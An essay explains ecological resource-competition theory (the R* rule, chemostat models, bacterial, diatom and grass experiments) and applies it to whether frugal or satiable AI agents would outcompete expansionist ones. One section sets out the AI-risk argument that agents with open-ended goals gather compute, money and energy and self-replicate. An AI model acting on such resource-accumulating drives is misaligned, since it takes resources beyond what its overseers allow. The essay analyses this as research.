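# Resource-ratio competition theory and whether frugal AI agents would outcompete expansionist ones

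## The question and the ideas it rests on

In ecology, resource-ratio competition theory describes how species compete for scarce resources. Its best-known result, the R* rule, applies when one resource is scarce and every species needs it. The species whose population can persist at the lowest level of that resource eventually displaces the others, even if some of them grow much faster when it is plentiful.

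The rule bears on whether AI agents that get by on little would outcompete agents that reinvest everything if computing power ("compute"), energy or paid work became scarce. AI agents run on compute, electricity and the income from paid work, and they may come to compete for all of these. An agent that puts every surplus back into its own growth will outgrow rivals that reinvest less for as long as supplies last. But such agents may not end up with nearly everything, because ecologists have a well-tested model in which the fastest grower often loses.

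In 1980 Hansen and Hubbell described a contest between two bacteria, *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, in a medium where the amino acid tryptophan was the scarce nutrient. According to *Determination of phage load and administration time in simulated occurrences*, a later modelling study that reuses their data, *Pseudomonas* had the higher maximum growth rate (0.91 per hour against 0.81) and started with about 200 times as many cells, but it disappeared in about 60 hours. Other tests have also mostly supported the theory, at least for small organisms. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a count of 25 studies on phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, all but two of which strongly supported it.

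Slow growers can also beat fast ones for reasons other than the R* rule, so such wins don't always support it. Abreu, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition*, grew five species of soil bacteria in all ten possible pairs and moved a fraction of each culture to fresh medium every day. When they discarded nine cells in ten, the lowest rate they tested, the slower species drove out the faster in seven pairs, and the other three pairs coexisted. When they discarded far more, the fast growers won. The team suspected that the slow species might grow relatively well when nutrients were scarce, which is close to what the R* rule requires. *Microbial experiments reveal surprising tradeoff*, an account of the work for other researchers, reports that a test did not support this idea. Toxins released by the slow growers may explain three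 of the seven cases, but the other four remained unexplained.

### The basic terms

Tilman (1980) defined a resource by two properties in *Resources*, the paper behind much of the modern theory. Having more of it makes a population grow faster, at least over some range, and the population consumes it. Warmth can speed growth, but it is not a resource because the population doesn't consume it. Processor time, electricity and paying customers' orders are resources for AI agents, because they help agents grow and whatever one agent uses is unavailable to the others. A published algorithm also helps agents grow, but it is not a resource in this sense because any number of them can use it at once. The limiting resource is the one whose shortage holds back growth. For example, algae in a pond may stop growing for lack of phosphorus even when they have all the light and nitrogen they can use.

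Growth also has to make up for losses. Organisms die, cells wash out of a culture vessel, machines wear out, and an agent on rented servers owes rent even if it earns nothing. The loss rate, written *m*, is the share of a population or of capital lost in each period. The break-even level, written R* (pronounced "R star"), is the resource level at which growth equals losses. A population shrinks when the resource is below R* and grows when it is above.

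Biologists can measure R* for each species separately. LibreTexts' *Resource competition*, a chapter of an open ecology textbook, describes a simple method in which a biologist sets out 20 pots of sterile soil, gives each a different dose of nitrogen fertiliser, and looks for the dose at which the plants just survive. Much of the theory's appeal comes from using measurements of species grown alone to predict what happens when they grow together.

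The link between the two is drawdown, the lowering of the available resource by its consumers. A growing population lowers the resource to its own R*, where its growth stops. The resource is then too scarce to sustain any competitor with a higher R*, even if the populations never meet.

Food carts in a city square illustrate the process. Suppose 600 people buy lunch there each day, split evenly among the carts, which belong to two companies, Red and Green. A Red cart needs 50 customers a day to cover its costs, while a Green cart is cheaper to run and needs 30. Red opens new carts much faster when trade is good, so in the early weeks most of the carts are Red. Once there are twelve carts, each gets 50 customers, so Red only breaks even and stops growing. Green still makes money at 50 and keeps adding carts. At fifteen carts, each gets 40 customers and every Red cart loses money. Red starts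 closing its carts and Green replaces them, until twenty Green carts serve 30 customers each.

Customers are the limiting resource here, and R* is 50 customers per cart for Red and 30 for Green. Red's disappearance is an example of competitive exclusion, the loss of all but one of the competitors for the same limiting resource. Red's speed gave it the lead in the early weeks but didn't affect which competitor survived. Green ended up with twenty carts, none of which made a profit.

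R* depends on the setting as well as on the companies. If the city doubled the rent for a pitch, both break-even numbers would rise, perhaps by different amounts, and their order could change. Ecologists use the term gleaner–opportunist trade-off for the pattern in which competitors that grow well on scarce resources grow slowly on plentiful ones, and vice versa. The rule does not require the frugal competitor to be slow, so Green would also win if it had both lower costs and faster growth.

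### Where the theory came from

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra began modelling animal populations after Umberto D'Ancona, who was studying Adriatic fisheries, asked him to explain the changing mix of fish in the markets during the First World War. In the resulting work, *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* (1928), he considered two species that eat the same food. Each has a growth rate when food is ample and a coefficient for how sharply that rate falls as food runs down. Volterra proved that the species with the larger ratio of growth rate to coefficient settles at a steady number while the other declines towards zero.

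That ratio is the depletion a species can bear before it stops growing, so Volterra's winner is the species with the lower R*, although that term only became common half a century later. A high growth rate helps in this model, but a greater need for food can cancel the advantage. The amount each individual eats doesn't affect which species wins, only how many of the winners the food can support.

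The Russian biologist Georgy Gause soon tested these theories in the laboratory, in the 1930s. In their review, *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) credit him with making the idea of competitive exclusion popular. They also describe Levin's later generalisation that, in a large class of models, the number of species that can stably coexist at equilibrium is no greater than the number of limiting factors, so one limiting factor allows only one species. Levin's limiting factors can include predators or the layout of a habitat as well as food, which makes the assumption that there is only one a demanding one in practice.

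Much of the theory after Volterra left out the resources that species compete for. Its equations gave each species a coefficient for the harm it did to the others, without representing how the harm came about. Tilman objected that such equations describe competition without explaining it, noting that Gause had to rely on intuition to judge how inhibitory substances would affect competition between two yeasts. Tilman listed a 1972 model by the American ecologist Robert MacArthur among those that included resources again. MacArthur had himself warned that models built around the feeding habits of particular species would lose the generality of the older equations.

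Tilman's answer was a graphical method that works for many kinds of resource. It needs four pieces of information: how fast the environment supplies the resources, how fast each species consumes them, how its growth responds to them, and how fast its members die. Two years later, Tilman (1982) expanded the approach into a book, *Resource Competition and Community Structure*, on how competition for resources can promote diversity.

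That account allows for diversity because it includes more than one resource. When a species needs both nitrogen and phosphorus, a curve of the combinations on which it just breaks even replaces the single R*. The outcome of competition can then depend on the ratio in which a habitat supplies the two, hence the name "resource-ratio", and at some ratios two competing species can both persist. The R* rule is the special case with one resource. Tilman classified resources as essential or substitutable by extending microeconomic theory, which other ecologists had brought into the field in the early 1970s.

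### Why the question arises for AI agents

Many writers on AI risk argue that an agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to gather resources, almost whatever that goal is, because money, compute and energy are useful for nearly everything. An obvious remedy is to build agents with bounded goals, which stop once they have a certain amount of something. The usual objection is that even if developers gave most agents bounded goals, the few that kept expanding would outcompete them for a growing share of resources, and the bounded majority would have less and less influence.

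The R* rule looks like a counterargument. Once resources are scarce, the rule favours whoever can live on the least, and an agent of modest ambitions sounds like an agent that can live on little. But needing little and wanting little are separate traits, and three definitions help to keep them apart:

- A frugal agent has a low R*. It can keep going on little, and the word implies nothing about how much it wants.
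- A satiable agent stops expanding at some size even when it could profitably grow further.
- An expansionist agent turns every surplus into further growth.

The competitor in each case is best treated as a lineage, meaning an agent together with its copies and successors. An agent that is content with one server but makes a thousand copies of itself does not count as satiable here.

In the square, Green was both frugal and expansionist. Suppose instead that Green's owner is content with five carts. Red then grows until it has seven carts, and stops there because each of the twelve carts in the square has 50 customers. Green remains comfortably profitable, and Red stays in business too. Now suppose that Red's owner wants only five carts and Green expands as far as it can. Green adds carts until each cart in the square has only 30 customers, and Red's five carts fail. Green's low costs kept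 it in business in both cases, and wanting only a few carts did not save Red.

A satiable agent has what ecologists call self-limitation, meaning that its growth slows as it gets larger, regardless of the resource level. Tilman's equations leave this out by assuming that competitors affect one another, and themselves, only through the resources they use. A population therefore grows whenever the resource is above its R*, however large it already is, which makes every competitor in the basic model an expansionist. The R* rule ranks these expansionists by frugality, so on its own it doesn't support the idea that agents with limited wants would win.

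LibreTexts describes the needs of a species as "satiated" once the resource is abundant, meaning that extra supplies no longer speed up growth. The term can obscure the fact that the population is still growing at about its maximum rate. For example, weeds keep spreading when fertiliser exceeds a certain dose, though the excess doesn't make them spread faster.

### Three meanings of winning

Whether frugal or satiable agents would "win" depends on whether winning means surviving, holding a large share of the resources, or excluding the others. Green did all three when it expanded without limit. With a ceiling of five carts, it survived and held five of the twelve carts but excluded nobody. Whether modest agents could go on existing in a crowded economy is a question about survival. The fear that a few expansionist agents might come to control most of the world's compute is about shares, and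 it could prove justified even if every modest agent survived. The R* rule directly predicts only exclusion.

Clark and colleagues define coexistence as the ability of species to persist over a stated area and period. They distinguish communities that last only if nothing disturbs them from those that recover after small shocks and those that recover after large ones. They also separate out transient states, in which numbers are still changing and the present mix may be a poor guide to the eventual one. A competitor on its way to exclusion can hold most of the resource for a long time, as Red did in the early weeks. If rents, technology or laws change before exclusion is complete, the predicted winner may never take over.

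Each side's share also depends on what one counts. With Green capped at five carts, Red has 58 per cent of the carts and of the customers. But Red's carts only break even, so Green makes all of the profit in the square, and its share of accumulated wealth could in time be very different from its share of carts.

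## How competition for one resource ends with a single winner

The food cart example showed which company would win, but not how long the contest would take or how uneven it would be along the way. Ecologists usually work this out for a chemostat, a laboratory vessel for growing microbes. Fresh nutrient solution flows in at a steady rate, and the mixture flows out at the same rate, carrying microbes and unused nutrient with it. Van Opheusden and Hemerik (2021) point out in *Some paradoxes in the Tilman model, how to avoid or accept them* that a lake with streams running in and out behaves in much the same way.

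### The model

Each competitor has its own equation, and one more equation describes the resource they share. For a competitor with population N,

dN/dt = [μR / (K + R) − m] × N

The left-hand side is the rate at which N changes. R is the level of free resource, the amount in the vessel not yet consumed. The other three symbols are fixed traits of the competitor. μ (mu) is its maximum growth rate before losses, which it approaches when the resource is abundant. K is the resource level at which it grows at half that maximum, so a competitor with a low K still grows well when little resource is left. As before, m is the loss rate.

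Because of the fraction R / (K + R), growth rises steeply with the resource when it is scarce and levels off when it is abundant. This curve is called the Monod function, after the French biologist Jacques Monod.

For the resource,

dR/dt = D(S − R) − consumption by all competitors

S is the resource level in the incoming solution, and also the level the vessel would reach if nothing lived in it. D is the share of the vessel's contents that the flow replaces each period. The inflow therefore brings in D × S units of resource per period, and the outflow removes D × R unused units. A competitor's consumption depends on its yield, the amount of population it produces from one unit of resource. With a yield of 1, its consumption equals its growth before losses, which is μR / (K + R) × N.

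The same symbols could describe AI agents that support themselves through paid jobs. R would be the number of unfilled jobs, and D(S − R) would mean that new jobs arrive steadily while a fixed share of the unfilled ones lapse. K would be the number of unfilled jobs at which an agent grows at half its maximum rate, so an agent with a low K would need fewer of them to reach that rate than an agent with a high K.

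### The break-even level

At R* growth equals losses, so R* is the value of R that solves

μR / (K + R) = m

Multiplying both sides by K + R gives μR = Km + mR. Moving mR to the left gives R(μ − m) = Km, and therefore

R* = Km / (μ − m)

The formula only makes sense if μ is greater than m, because a competitor whose maximum growth rate is below its loss rate shrinks at every resource level. A competitor also needs R* to be below S, because otherwise even an unoccupied vessel holds too little of the resource to sustain it.

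In an example with two competitors, F (frugal) has μ = 0.5 and K = 1, while E (expansionist) has μ = 2 and K = 10. E can grow four times as fast as F before losses, but it needs ten times as much free resource to reach half its maximum growth rate. Both lose a tenth of their population per period (m = 0.1) and have a yield of 1. The flow replaces a tenth of the vessel's contents per period (D = 0.1), and the supply level S is 20. Both are expansionists in this basic model, so the names refer only to F's low resource needs and E's rapid growth.

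R* is 1 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for F and 10 × 0.1 / 1.9 = 0.526 for E. The table gives their growth rates, net of losses, at four levels of free resource.

| Free resource (R) | Net growth of F | Net growth of E |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (full supply) | 0.376 | 1.233 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 0.526 (R* of E) | 0.072 | 0 |
| 0.25 (R* of F) | 0 | −0.051 |

These are continuously compounded rates per period, so a rate of 1.233 would multiply a population by about 3.4 in one period, and a rate of 0.376 would multiply it by about 1.5. The two growth curves cross at a resource level of 2, with E growing faster above that level and F growing faster below it.

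### The contest in time

Suppose F and E each start with 0.1 units of population, and the vessel holds nearly the full 20 units of free resource. Both have plenty for the first few periods. E doubles about every 0.56 periods and F about every 1.8. By period 3, E has 3.7 units and F has 0.3, but free resource has fallen only to 16.

The resource then runs short quickly, because each further doubling of E takes several units out of the vessel. Free resource drops to about 9 by period 4 and falls below 2 just before period 5. From then on F grows faster than E, but the change is not yet visible in the population counts. At period 6, E has 18.8 units, more than 96 per cent of their combined total, and F has 0.7.

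By then E has almost stopped growing, because free resource is close to E's break-even level of 0.526. Without F, E would settle at 19.47 units. But F still grows at 0.072 per period at that resource level, which doubles its population in just under ten periods. As F grows, it consumes more, free resource falls below 0.526, and E starts to shrink. The two populations are equal around period 54, with about 9.8 units each and free resource at 0.36. F has 90 per cent of the total population by about period 93 and 99 per cent by about period 139. Towards the end, with free resource near 0.25, E shrinks at about 0.051 per period, halving every 13.5 periods. F ends with 19.75 units.

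If each period were a month, E would stay in the lead for four and a half years, and F would need more than eleven years to reach 99 per cent. Someone who studied only the first three years of this market would probably conclude that fast expansion wins.

Starting numbers affect the timing but not the result. If F began with 0.001 units instead of 0.1, it would overtake E about 64 periods later.

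F wins by growing until only 0.25 units of free resource are left, which is too little for E. If F had stopped growing at a few units, as Green did at its ceiling of five carts, it would not have displaced E. Each unit of F can survive on less free resource than a unit of E can, but F as a whole consumes slightly more and leaves less for any newcomer. Of the two units of resource that flow in each period, F consumes 1.975, while E on its own would consume 1.947.

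*Competition*, a chapter from a Utrecht University course, describes how the consumer that depletes the shared resource most is typically the only survivor. Some theorists call this the pessimization principle because the resource ends up at its lowest possible level. The chapter derives the result for a vessel that, unlike a chemostat, has no inflow or outflow, and in which organisms release their nutrients when they die. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on how a chemostat supplies the resource.

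### Why two competitors cannot share one resource

F could hold steady only at a resource level of 0.25, and E only at 0.526. The vessel has a single level of free resource at any moment, so they cannot both hold steady. *Noise-induced Extinction in Hierarchical Food Webs* (2026) uses this argument in a larger predator-prey model. If two consumers eat the same prey and don't otherwise interact, they could coexist only if the prey were at two different densities at once.

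That rules out a lasting balance but doesn't show which competitor survives. To find out, we can let each one settle alone and then add a few individuals of the other. When E has settled, free resource is at 0.526, and the added F population grows. When F has settled, free resource is at 0.25, and the added E population dies out.

A complete proof also has to cover every other starting point and any number of competitors. Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman gave the first one in 1977, according to *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (Rapaport and Veruete, 2017). The theorem applies to competitors that follow Monod curves and have the same loss rate D, as F and E do. Suppose that one competitor has a lower R* than all the rest, that this R* is below S, and that the competitor starts with a population above zero. Then free resource tends to that R*, the competitor's population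 tends to S − R* (for a yield of 1), and every other population tends to zero.

Rapaport and Veruete's proof needs only elementary calculus. The sum of the free resource and all the populations tends towards S, because whatever the competitors consume becomes population and everything leaves the vessel at the same rate. Free resource cannot stay above the highest R* for good, since every competitor would be growing and consuming more. It cannot stay below the lowest R* either, since every competitor would be shrinking while the inflow added more resource. So it eventually stays within a small margin of the range between the two.

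Within that range, the competitor with the lowest R* at least breaks even, and the one with the highest R* at best breaks even. They can't both exactly break even, so the second shrinks relative to the first until it is negligible. The same argument then applies to the remaining competitor with the highest R*, and so on until one is left. For F and E, the range is 0.25 to 0.526, far below the level of 2 at which E would regain its advantage.

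In 1978 Hsu extended the theorem to competitors with different loss rates, and in 1985 Butler and Wolkowicz proved it for any growth curves that rise with the resource, provided that the loss rates are equal. In 2017 Rapaport and Veruete described the general case, with any rising curves and any loss rates, as still open. Part of the difficulty is that general growth curves can cross several times, so a competitor may dominate for a while without winning in the end. Two Monod curves can cross only once above zero, which is why the lead changes only once between F and E.

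### Ties and near-ties

If two competitors have exactly the same R*, neither can draw the resource down to a level too low for the other to survive. Van Opheusden and Hemerik consider two consumers with identical growth curves, where one consumer uses 10 per cent less resource for each unit of growth. They find that the ratio of the two populations never changes, so a thrifty newcomer that starts out rare remains rare.

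Exact ties are unlikely, but near-ties may not be, especially among AI agents that use the same models and chips. In another of their examples, an invader has a K 10 per cent lower than the resident's and is otherwise equally fast. At the resource level the resident has set, the invader grows at about 0.053 per unit of time. If its K is only 2 per cent lower, it grows at about 0.010. It still wins, but the early part of the takeover lasts roughly five times as long, leaving more time for a market change to reverse the ranking.

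### What the theorem assumes

The supply is constant, meaning D and S never change. If the supply kept growing or the loss rate jumped, the level of free resource might often be above 2, where E has the advantage.

The vessel is perfectly mixed, so every competitor faces the same level of free resource and none can keep a private share. This assumption matters for resources that people own, because F can starve E only if both draw on a common pool.

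The theory assumes that competitors don't interfere with one another. Toxins like those suspected in the soil bacteria would break this assumption, and so would sabotage or price-fixing among firms.

In the model, growth responds immediately to the current resource level, so a competitor cannot live on savings when the resource is below its R*. A company with cash in the bank, however, can run at a loss for years. Such savings would delay exclusion, and might prevent it if conditions improved before the money ran out.

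The equations also treat a population as a continuous quantity that can fall to any tiny fraction and still recover. In an example from Van Opheusden and Hemerik, a single consumer grows quickly on a resource that flows in slowly. Its population overshoots to about 0.40, roughly nine times the 0.043 that the supply can sustain, then crashes and rebounds in shrinking waves. The consumer always survives the troughs in the model, but a real population could easily die out in one, even if the rule predicted it would win. Laboratory and field tests are needed to show how much such departures from the model matter in practice.

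### What R* contains and what it leaves out

The formula for R* contains only μ, K and m, and raising μ lowers R*. If E kept its μ of 2 and had F's K of 1, its R* would be 0.053 and it would beat F easily. E loses because it grows poorly when little of the resource is left, and its high maximum growth rate doesn't fully make up for that. To get a lower R* than F, E would have to reduce its K from 10 to below 4.75.

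When the resource is very scarce, growth before losses is roughly μ/K times R. The ratio μ/K is 0.5 for F and 0.2 for E, so F's growth before losses is about two and a half times E's at the same R. But E has the higher ratio of growth in ideal conditions to losses, μ/m, at 20 compared with 5 for F. *Competition* notes more generally that the species with the highest μ/m can lose.

Supply does not appear in the formula. If S doubled to 40, F would end with 39.75 units instead of 19.75, and free resource would return to 0.25. Van Opheusden and Hemerik illustrate this with a farmer who fertilises lettuce that snails are eating. The lettuce grows faster, but once the numbers settle there are more snails and the same amount of lettuce. Likewise, a one-off expansion of computing capacity would leave agents no better supplied in this model, because their numbers would grow until free capacity was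 as scarce as before. Supply decides the winner only when it is very low. With S at 0.4, F could survive, but E would die out even if E were alone in the vessel.

R* also doesn't depend on yield, and neither did Volterra's ratio. This is harder to accept, because people seem to mean yield when they talk about efficiency. Yield drops out because μ measures growth rather than the amount of resource taken in. If F needed four units of resource for each unit of growth instead of one, with the same μ and K, its R* would still be 0.25 and it would still displace E, but it would end with only 4.94 units.

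Van Opheusden and Hemerik give a fuller example of a wasteful consumer winning. Consumer B lives alone in a system that receives 1.2 units of resource per unit of time. It uses a sixth of this, sustains a population of 0.8 and holds free resource at its R* of 1. Consumer A then arrives. It needs four times as much resource per unit of growth, but its K is 10 per cent lower, so it grows a little faster at any given resource level and has an R* of 0.9. A drives B to extinction and ends with a population of 0.3.

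Three quarters of the incoming resource still flows out unused when B disappears. B starves because its growth depends on the level of free resource, which has fallen just below what B needs. A resource can therefore be scarce enough to exclude a competitor even when most of it goes unused. Similarly, idle machines in a market for computing power would not by themselves show that every agent could cover its costs.

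Whether thrift helps a competitor depends on what it does with the resource it saves. Suppose E becomes able to get twice as much growth from each unit of resource. If it keeps taking in as much as before, its μ rises from 2 to 4 and its R* falls from 0.526 to 0.256, almost as low as F's. If it takes in half as much instead, its growth is unchanged and its R* stays at 0.526. F can also use the resource that E leaves behind.

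The same holds for an AI agent that learns to do a job with half the computing power. If it uses the saving to take on more jobs, or to keep operating when jobs are few, it becomes more frugal in the R* sense. If it leaves the spare capacity for others, it uses less computing power but its chances against its rivals don't improve.

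## How well the rule predicts real competition

Biologists can measure R* on species grown alone, so they can predict which species will win before a competition begins and then test the prediction. Masci, Grognard and colleagues (2012), in *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria*, call this a striking feature of the theory. They cite successful tests with bacteria and phytoplankton, as well as observations from a lake where the species with the lowest break-even level for phosphate or silicate won when that nutrient was limiting.

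However, a correct forecast doesn't always show that frugality beats speed. If the species with the lower R* also grows faster, assuming that fast growers always win would give the same forecast, so we need to know which species in each experiment grew faster.

### Bacteria competing for tryptophan

In Hansen and Hubbell's contest, *Pseudomonas* lost to *E. coli* despite having a higher maximum growth rate, but the medium contained too little tryptophan for it to grow near that rate. According to *Determination of phage load and administration time in simulated occurrences*, the medium contained 0.1 milligrams of tryptophan per litre. At that concentration *E. coli* could grow at 0.79 per hour, close to its maximum, while *Pseudomonas* could grow at only 0.22, about a quarter of its maximum.

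By these figures, *Pseudomonas* needed about 100 times as much tryptophan as *E. coli* to reach half its maximum rate (a K of roughly 0.31 milligrams per litre, against 0.003). The formula for R* then gives *E. coli* a break-even level about 90 times lower at any loss rate *Pseudomonas* could survive on its own. *E. coli* started with 334 cells per millilitre to *Pseudomonas*'s 88,516 and outnumbered it after about nine hours. A steady growth advantage of 0.57 per hour would close that gap in just under ten hours, so the timing also fits.

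*Pseudomonas* would have grown faster than *E. coli* only above about 2.5 milligrams of tryptophan per litre, 25 times the concentration supplied. The experiment is good evidence that the species with the lower R* can win from a very poor start. It doesn't reproduce what happens with F and E, where the eventual loser first takes nearly everything.

Forecasts of timing can be wrong even when the winner is easy to predict. In 1973 Jost and colleagues grew *E. coli* on glucose with another bacterium, *Azotobacter vinelandii*. *E. coli* had both the higher maximum growth rate and the lower K, and it won. *Determination of phage load* calculated a growth rate of 0.07 per hour for *Azotobacter* from the published growth constants, but this didn't fit the data. A rate of 0.20, almost three times as high, fitted better. The paper's model didn't track glucose, which may explain the mismatch.

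### Diatoms at different temperatures

Tilman and colleagues (1981), in *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient*, tested whether the rule could predict a change of winner between two diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*. Diatoms are algae that build their cell walls from silica, so they stop growing when silicate runs out. The team measured how each species grew on silicate at a range of temperatures and used the results to predict that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20°C and that *Synedra* would win above it. Both predictions were correct in experiments between 8 and 24°C. In many cases the model also roughly matched how the populations and the silicate changed over time.

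The table uses the team's growth constants at two temperatures. The last column gives R*, calculated with an illustrative loss rate of 0.1 per day. The calculation leaves out a threshold that the team included in their growth curves. Including it would raise each value slightly.

| Temperature | Species | Maximum growth rate (μ, per day) | K (micromoles of silicate per litre) | R* (same units as K) |
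|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13°C | *Asterionella* | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| 13°C | *Synedra* | 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.77 |
| 24°C | *Asterionella* | 0.66 | 10 | 1.79 |
| 24°C | *Synedra* | 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.77 |

The ranking changed because *Asterionella* grew much worse on scarce silicate in warm water, while *Synedra*'s constants were the same at both temperatures. Neither species was more frugal in general, and the same could be true of two AI agents if, for example, one used more electricity and the other needed more expensive chips.

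At both temperatures in the table, the winner also had the higher maximum growth rate. The same was true at 8°C, where *Synedra*'s maximum was only 0.16 per day, while *Asterionella* had already reached 0.35 at 4°C. Picking winners by maximum growth rate alone would have given the same results. The experiment supports R* as a way to forecast competition, but it doesn't show a slow, frugal species beating a fast one.

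At 20°C, the team found no significant difference between the two species' silicate requirements, so the theory gave no reason to expect either species to win. But *Synedra* displaced *Asterionella* from every starting mixture. *Synedra* may have had a slightly lower R* that the measurements were too imprecise to detect, or something other than silicate may have determined the outcome.

Algae also break one of the basic model's assumptions, because they can store nutrients and keep growing after the supply in the water has run low. Masci and colleagues report that in a standard model of algae with internal stores, the species with the lowest break-even level still displaces the others, provided that the inflow and loss rate stay constant.

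### Grasses competing for nitrogen and light

Plants rooted in soil grow in very different conditions from microbes in a stirred vessel. Wedin and Tilman (1993), in *Competition among grasses along a nitrogen gradient*, grew four perennial grasses in Minnesota for five years, each alone and some in pairs. The soils ranged from pure sand to pure black soil, and some extra plots received nitrogen fertiliser.

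The researchers started the contests in several ways to test whether early arrival mattered. In some plots they sowed both species together, and in others they sowed one into a year-old stand of its rival. They also grew some pairs side by side, separated by a divider that they removed after a year.

Each species' R* was measured as the nitrogen left in the soil where it grew alone. Plants take up nitrogen as nitrate and ammonium, and little bluestem left less of both than Kentucky bluegrass or quackgrass did. By the fifth year, it had displaced or greatly reduced both grasses on the unfertilised soils, regardless of the starting conditions. Quackgrass left less nitrate than rough bentgrass and likewise displaced or greatly reduced it. Bluegrass and quackgrass left similar amounts of nitrate, and neither displaced the other.

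Nitrate therefore predicted the outcome for all four pairs, which is impressive for a field experiment with large plants, but other measures would have done worse. Bluegrass and quackgrass left different amounts of ammonium, so ammonium would have predicted a winner where there was none. It would also have failed to predict that quackgrass would beat bentgrass, because those two left similar amounts. The total of nitrate and ammonium would have been right for three of the four pairs. Someone who had to choose the measure before the experiment could easily have made less accurate predictions than Wedin and Tilman's.

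The rule did less well in the fertilised plots, where extra growth and dead leaves shaded the ground and made light scarce. In three of the four pairs, the result after five years depended on how the contest had started. Quackgrass and bentgrass were the only pair with the same winner from every start.

The difference probably comes from how plants obtain light. Plants draw nitrate from soil that their neighbours' roots can also reach, so a frugal plant can lower the level for everyone. Light comes from above, and a tall plant takes it before it reaches the seedlings underneath. A seedling that needs less light than its neighbour gains nothing from this if the neighbour already stands over it. Wedin and Tilman concluded that they couldn't rule out an advantage for established plants in competition for light, although their results on unfertilised soil counted against one in competition for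 nitrogen.

Position can matter for microbes as well. *Survival of the first rather than the fittest* describes two strains of the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis*, one of which grew about half as fast as the other. In liquid culture, the faster strain took over with an advantage of 0.291 per hour, close to the 0.298 predicted from the strains' separate growth rates. On an electrode, where the cells formed a film, arriving first mattered more than growing faster. The experiment compared growth rates and did not test R*, but it shows that measurements from a well-mixed liquid can fail to predict how organisms that stay in one place will compete.

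Theory gives another reason for caution about such organisms. Masci and colleagues describe a model of bacteria attached to a surface, in which each species' growth depends on the amount of resource per unit of its own population. This self-limitation allows several attached species to coexist on a single resource. If free-floating species are also present, at most one of them survives, the one with the lowest break-even level.

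### The dispute over the record

Individual experiments can be unrepresentative, but a 2005 review led by the ecologist T. E. Miller covered 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's original work. The team found only 26 well-designed studies, containing 42 tests of the theory's predictions, and about 75 per cent of the tests supported it. For the R* rule in particular, they counted eight papers in favour and five against.

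Wilson and colleagues (2007), in _Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?_, re-examined those 13 papers, some of which they already knew well. They judged that 12 supported the rule and that the other didn't meet the conditions for a proper test. So at least four of the five papers that Miller's team had counted against the rule supported it, in their view. They added that Miller's review had missed many more supporting experiments on microbes and aquatic life.

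Two groups of specialists have read the same papers very differently, and the grass experiment shows how easily this can happen. Its plots support the rule in four pairs or in two, depending on whether a reader looks at nitrate or ammonium. Readers also have to decide whether an experiment ran for long enough and whether only one resource was limiting. These decisions are legitimate, but a reader who already knows the outcome can be quicker to find flaws in an experiment that contradicts their view than in one that supports it.

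In their 2007 reply, *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, Miller, Burns and colleagues agreed that most of the well-conducted experiments supported the theory. They were mainly concerned that so few of the papers citing Tilman had tested the theory's predictions properly, and that most of the good tests used freshwater algae or plants in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. They considered evidence especially scarce for the predictions about supply and consumption rates.

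Wilson's team seem to have the better case on the R* rule. The count of 25 phytoplankton studies, which largely favours the rule, also supports their case. But Miller's complaint about the narrow range of the evidence stands even if all 13 papers support the rule, because more experiments with algae in flasks would do little to show whether it holds for forests or firms.

### The paradox of the plankton

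The most familiar objection to the rule comes from phytoplankton, which have also provided much of its support. Masci and colleagues put the number of phytoplankton species at more than 200,000, and many of them live in the same water and need the same few nutrients. The ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton, because the principle of competitive exclusion had led him to expect a single survivor. *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox* notes that genetic surveys have made the puzzle harder by revealing far more variety than biologists had recognised.

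Some explanations for coexistence are consistent with the R* rule. Changing conditions may keep reversing the ranking before any species wins, or different species may run short of different nutrients. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Masci and colleagues quote, thought the competitive exclusion principle was valuable because it made biologists account for every apparent case of coexistence. This approach has led to a lot of good research, but it also makes the principle hard to refute. Almost any natural habitat violates at least one of the principle's assumptions, so experiments that test predictions made in advance are more convincing than explanations found afterwards.

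Behrenfeld, Bisson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Phytoplankton community structuring in the absence of resource-based competitive exclusion* that phytoplankton in the sea rarely compete directly for nutrients, because the cells are too far apart. Each cell depletes the nutrients in a small zone of water around itself, which one of their calculations assumes is five times as wide as the cell. One cell directly reduces another's supply only when their zones overlap.

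The team estimate that neighbouring cells are on average about 380 body lengths apart in the poorest water and 130 in the richest, where they still fill only 0.0017 per cent of the volume. They also draw on field surveys by Edward Hulburt, who calculated that these zones would mostly overlap only above about 100 million cells per litre. The densities he observed were at least 100 times lower everywhere except in two shallow estuaries.

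In many computer models of nutrient-poor seas, small cells drive out large ones because they are better at taking up scarce nutrients. This prediction fails in the real ocean, where large cells become rare in such waters but persist.

The failed prediction is a serious problem for those models. The argument from spacing is less convincing as an objection to the R* rule, because competitors can starve one another from a distance by lowering the general level of the resource in the water. Hansen and Hubbell's bacteria reached about 6.5 million cells per millilitre, or roughly 54 micrometres between neighbours. For cells one or two micrometres long, that is 27 to 54 body lengths, much too far for zones five cells wide to overlap, but one species still eliminated the other.

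Behrenfeld and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that a bloom, a rapid build-up of one species, lowers the nutrient level for every other species. They also find that the usual growth equation, which has the same form as the Monod function, is compatible with widely spaced cells. So the disagreement is more about what keeps each population in check than about whether cells affect one another's nutrient supply.

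Their answer gives a large role to grazing by zooplankton, the small animals that eat phytoplankton. In their model, which includes grazers of different sizes, every size class of phytoplankton survived across the full range of nutrient levels found in the ocean. In *Phytoplankton community structuring and succession in a competition-neutral resource landscape*, Behrenfeld, Boss and Halsey (2021) had already argued that grazers that choose prey in proportion to their own size could explain why small cells predominate in stable waters.

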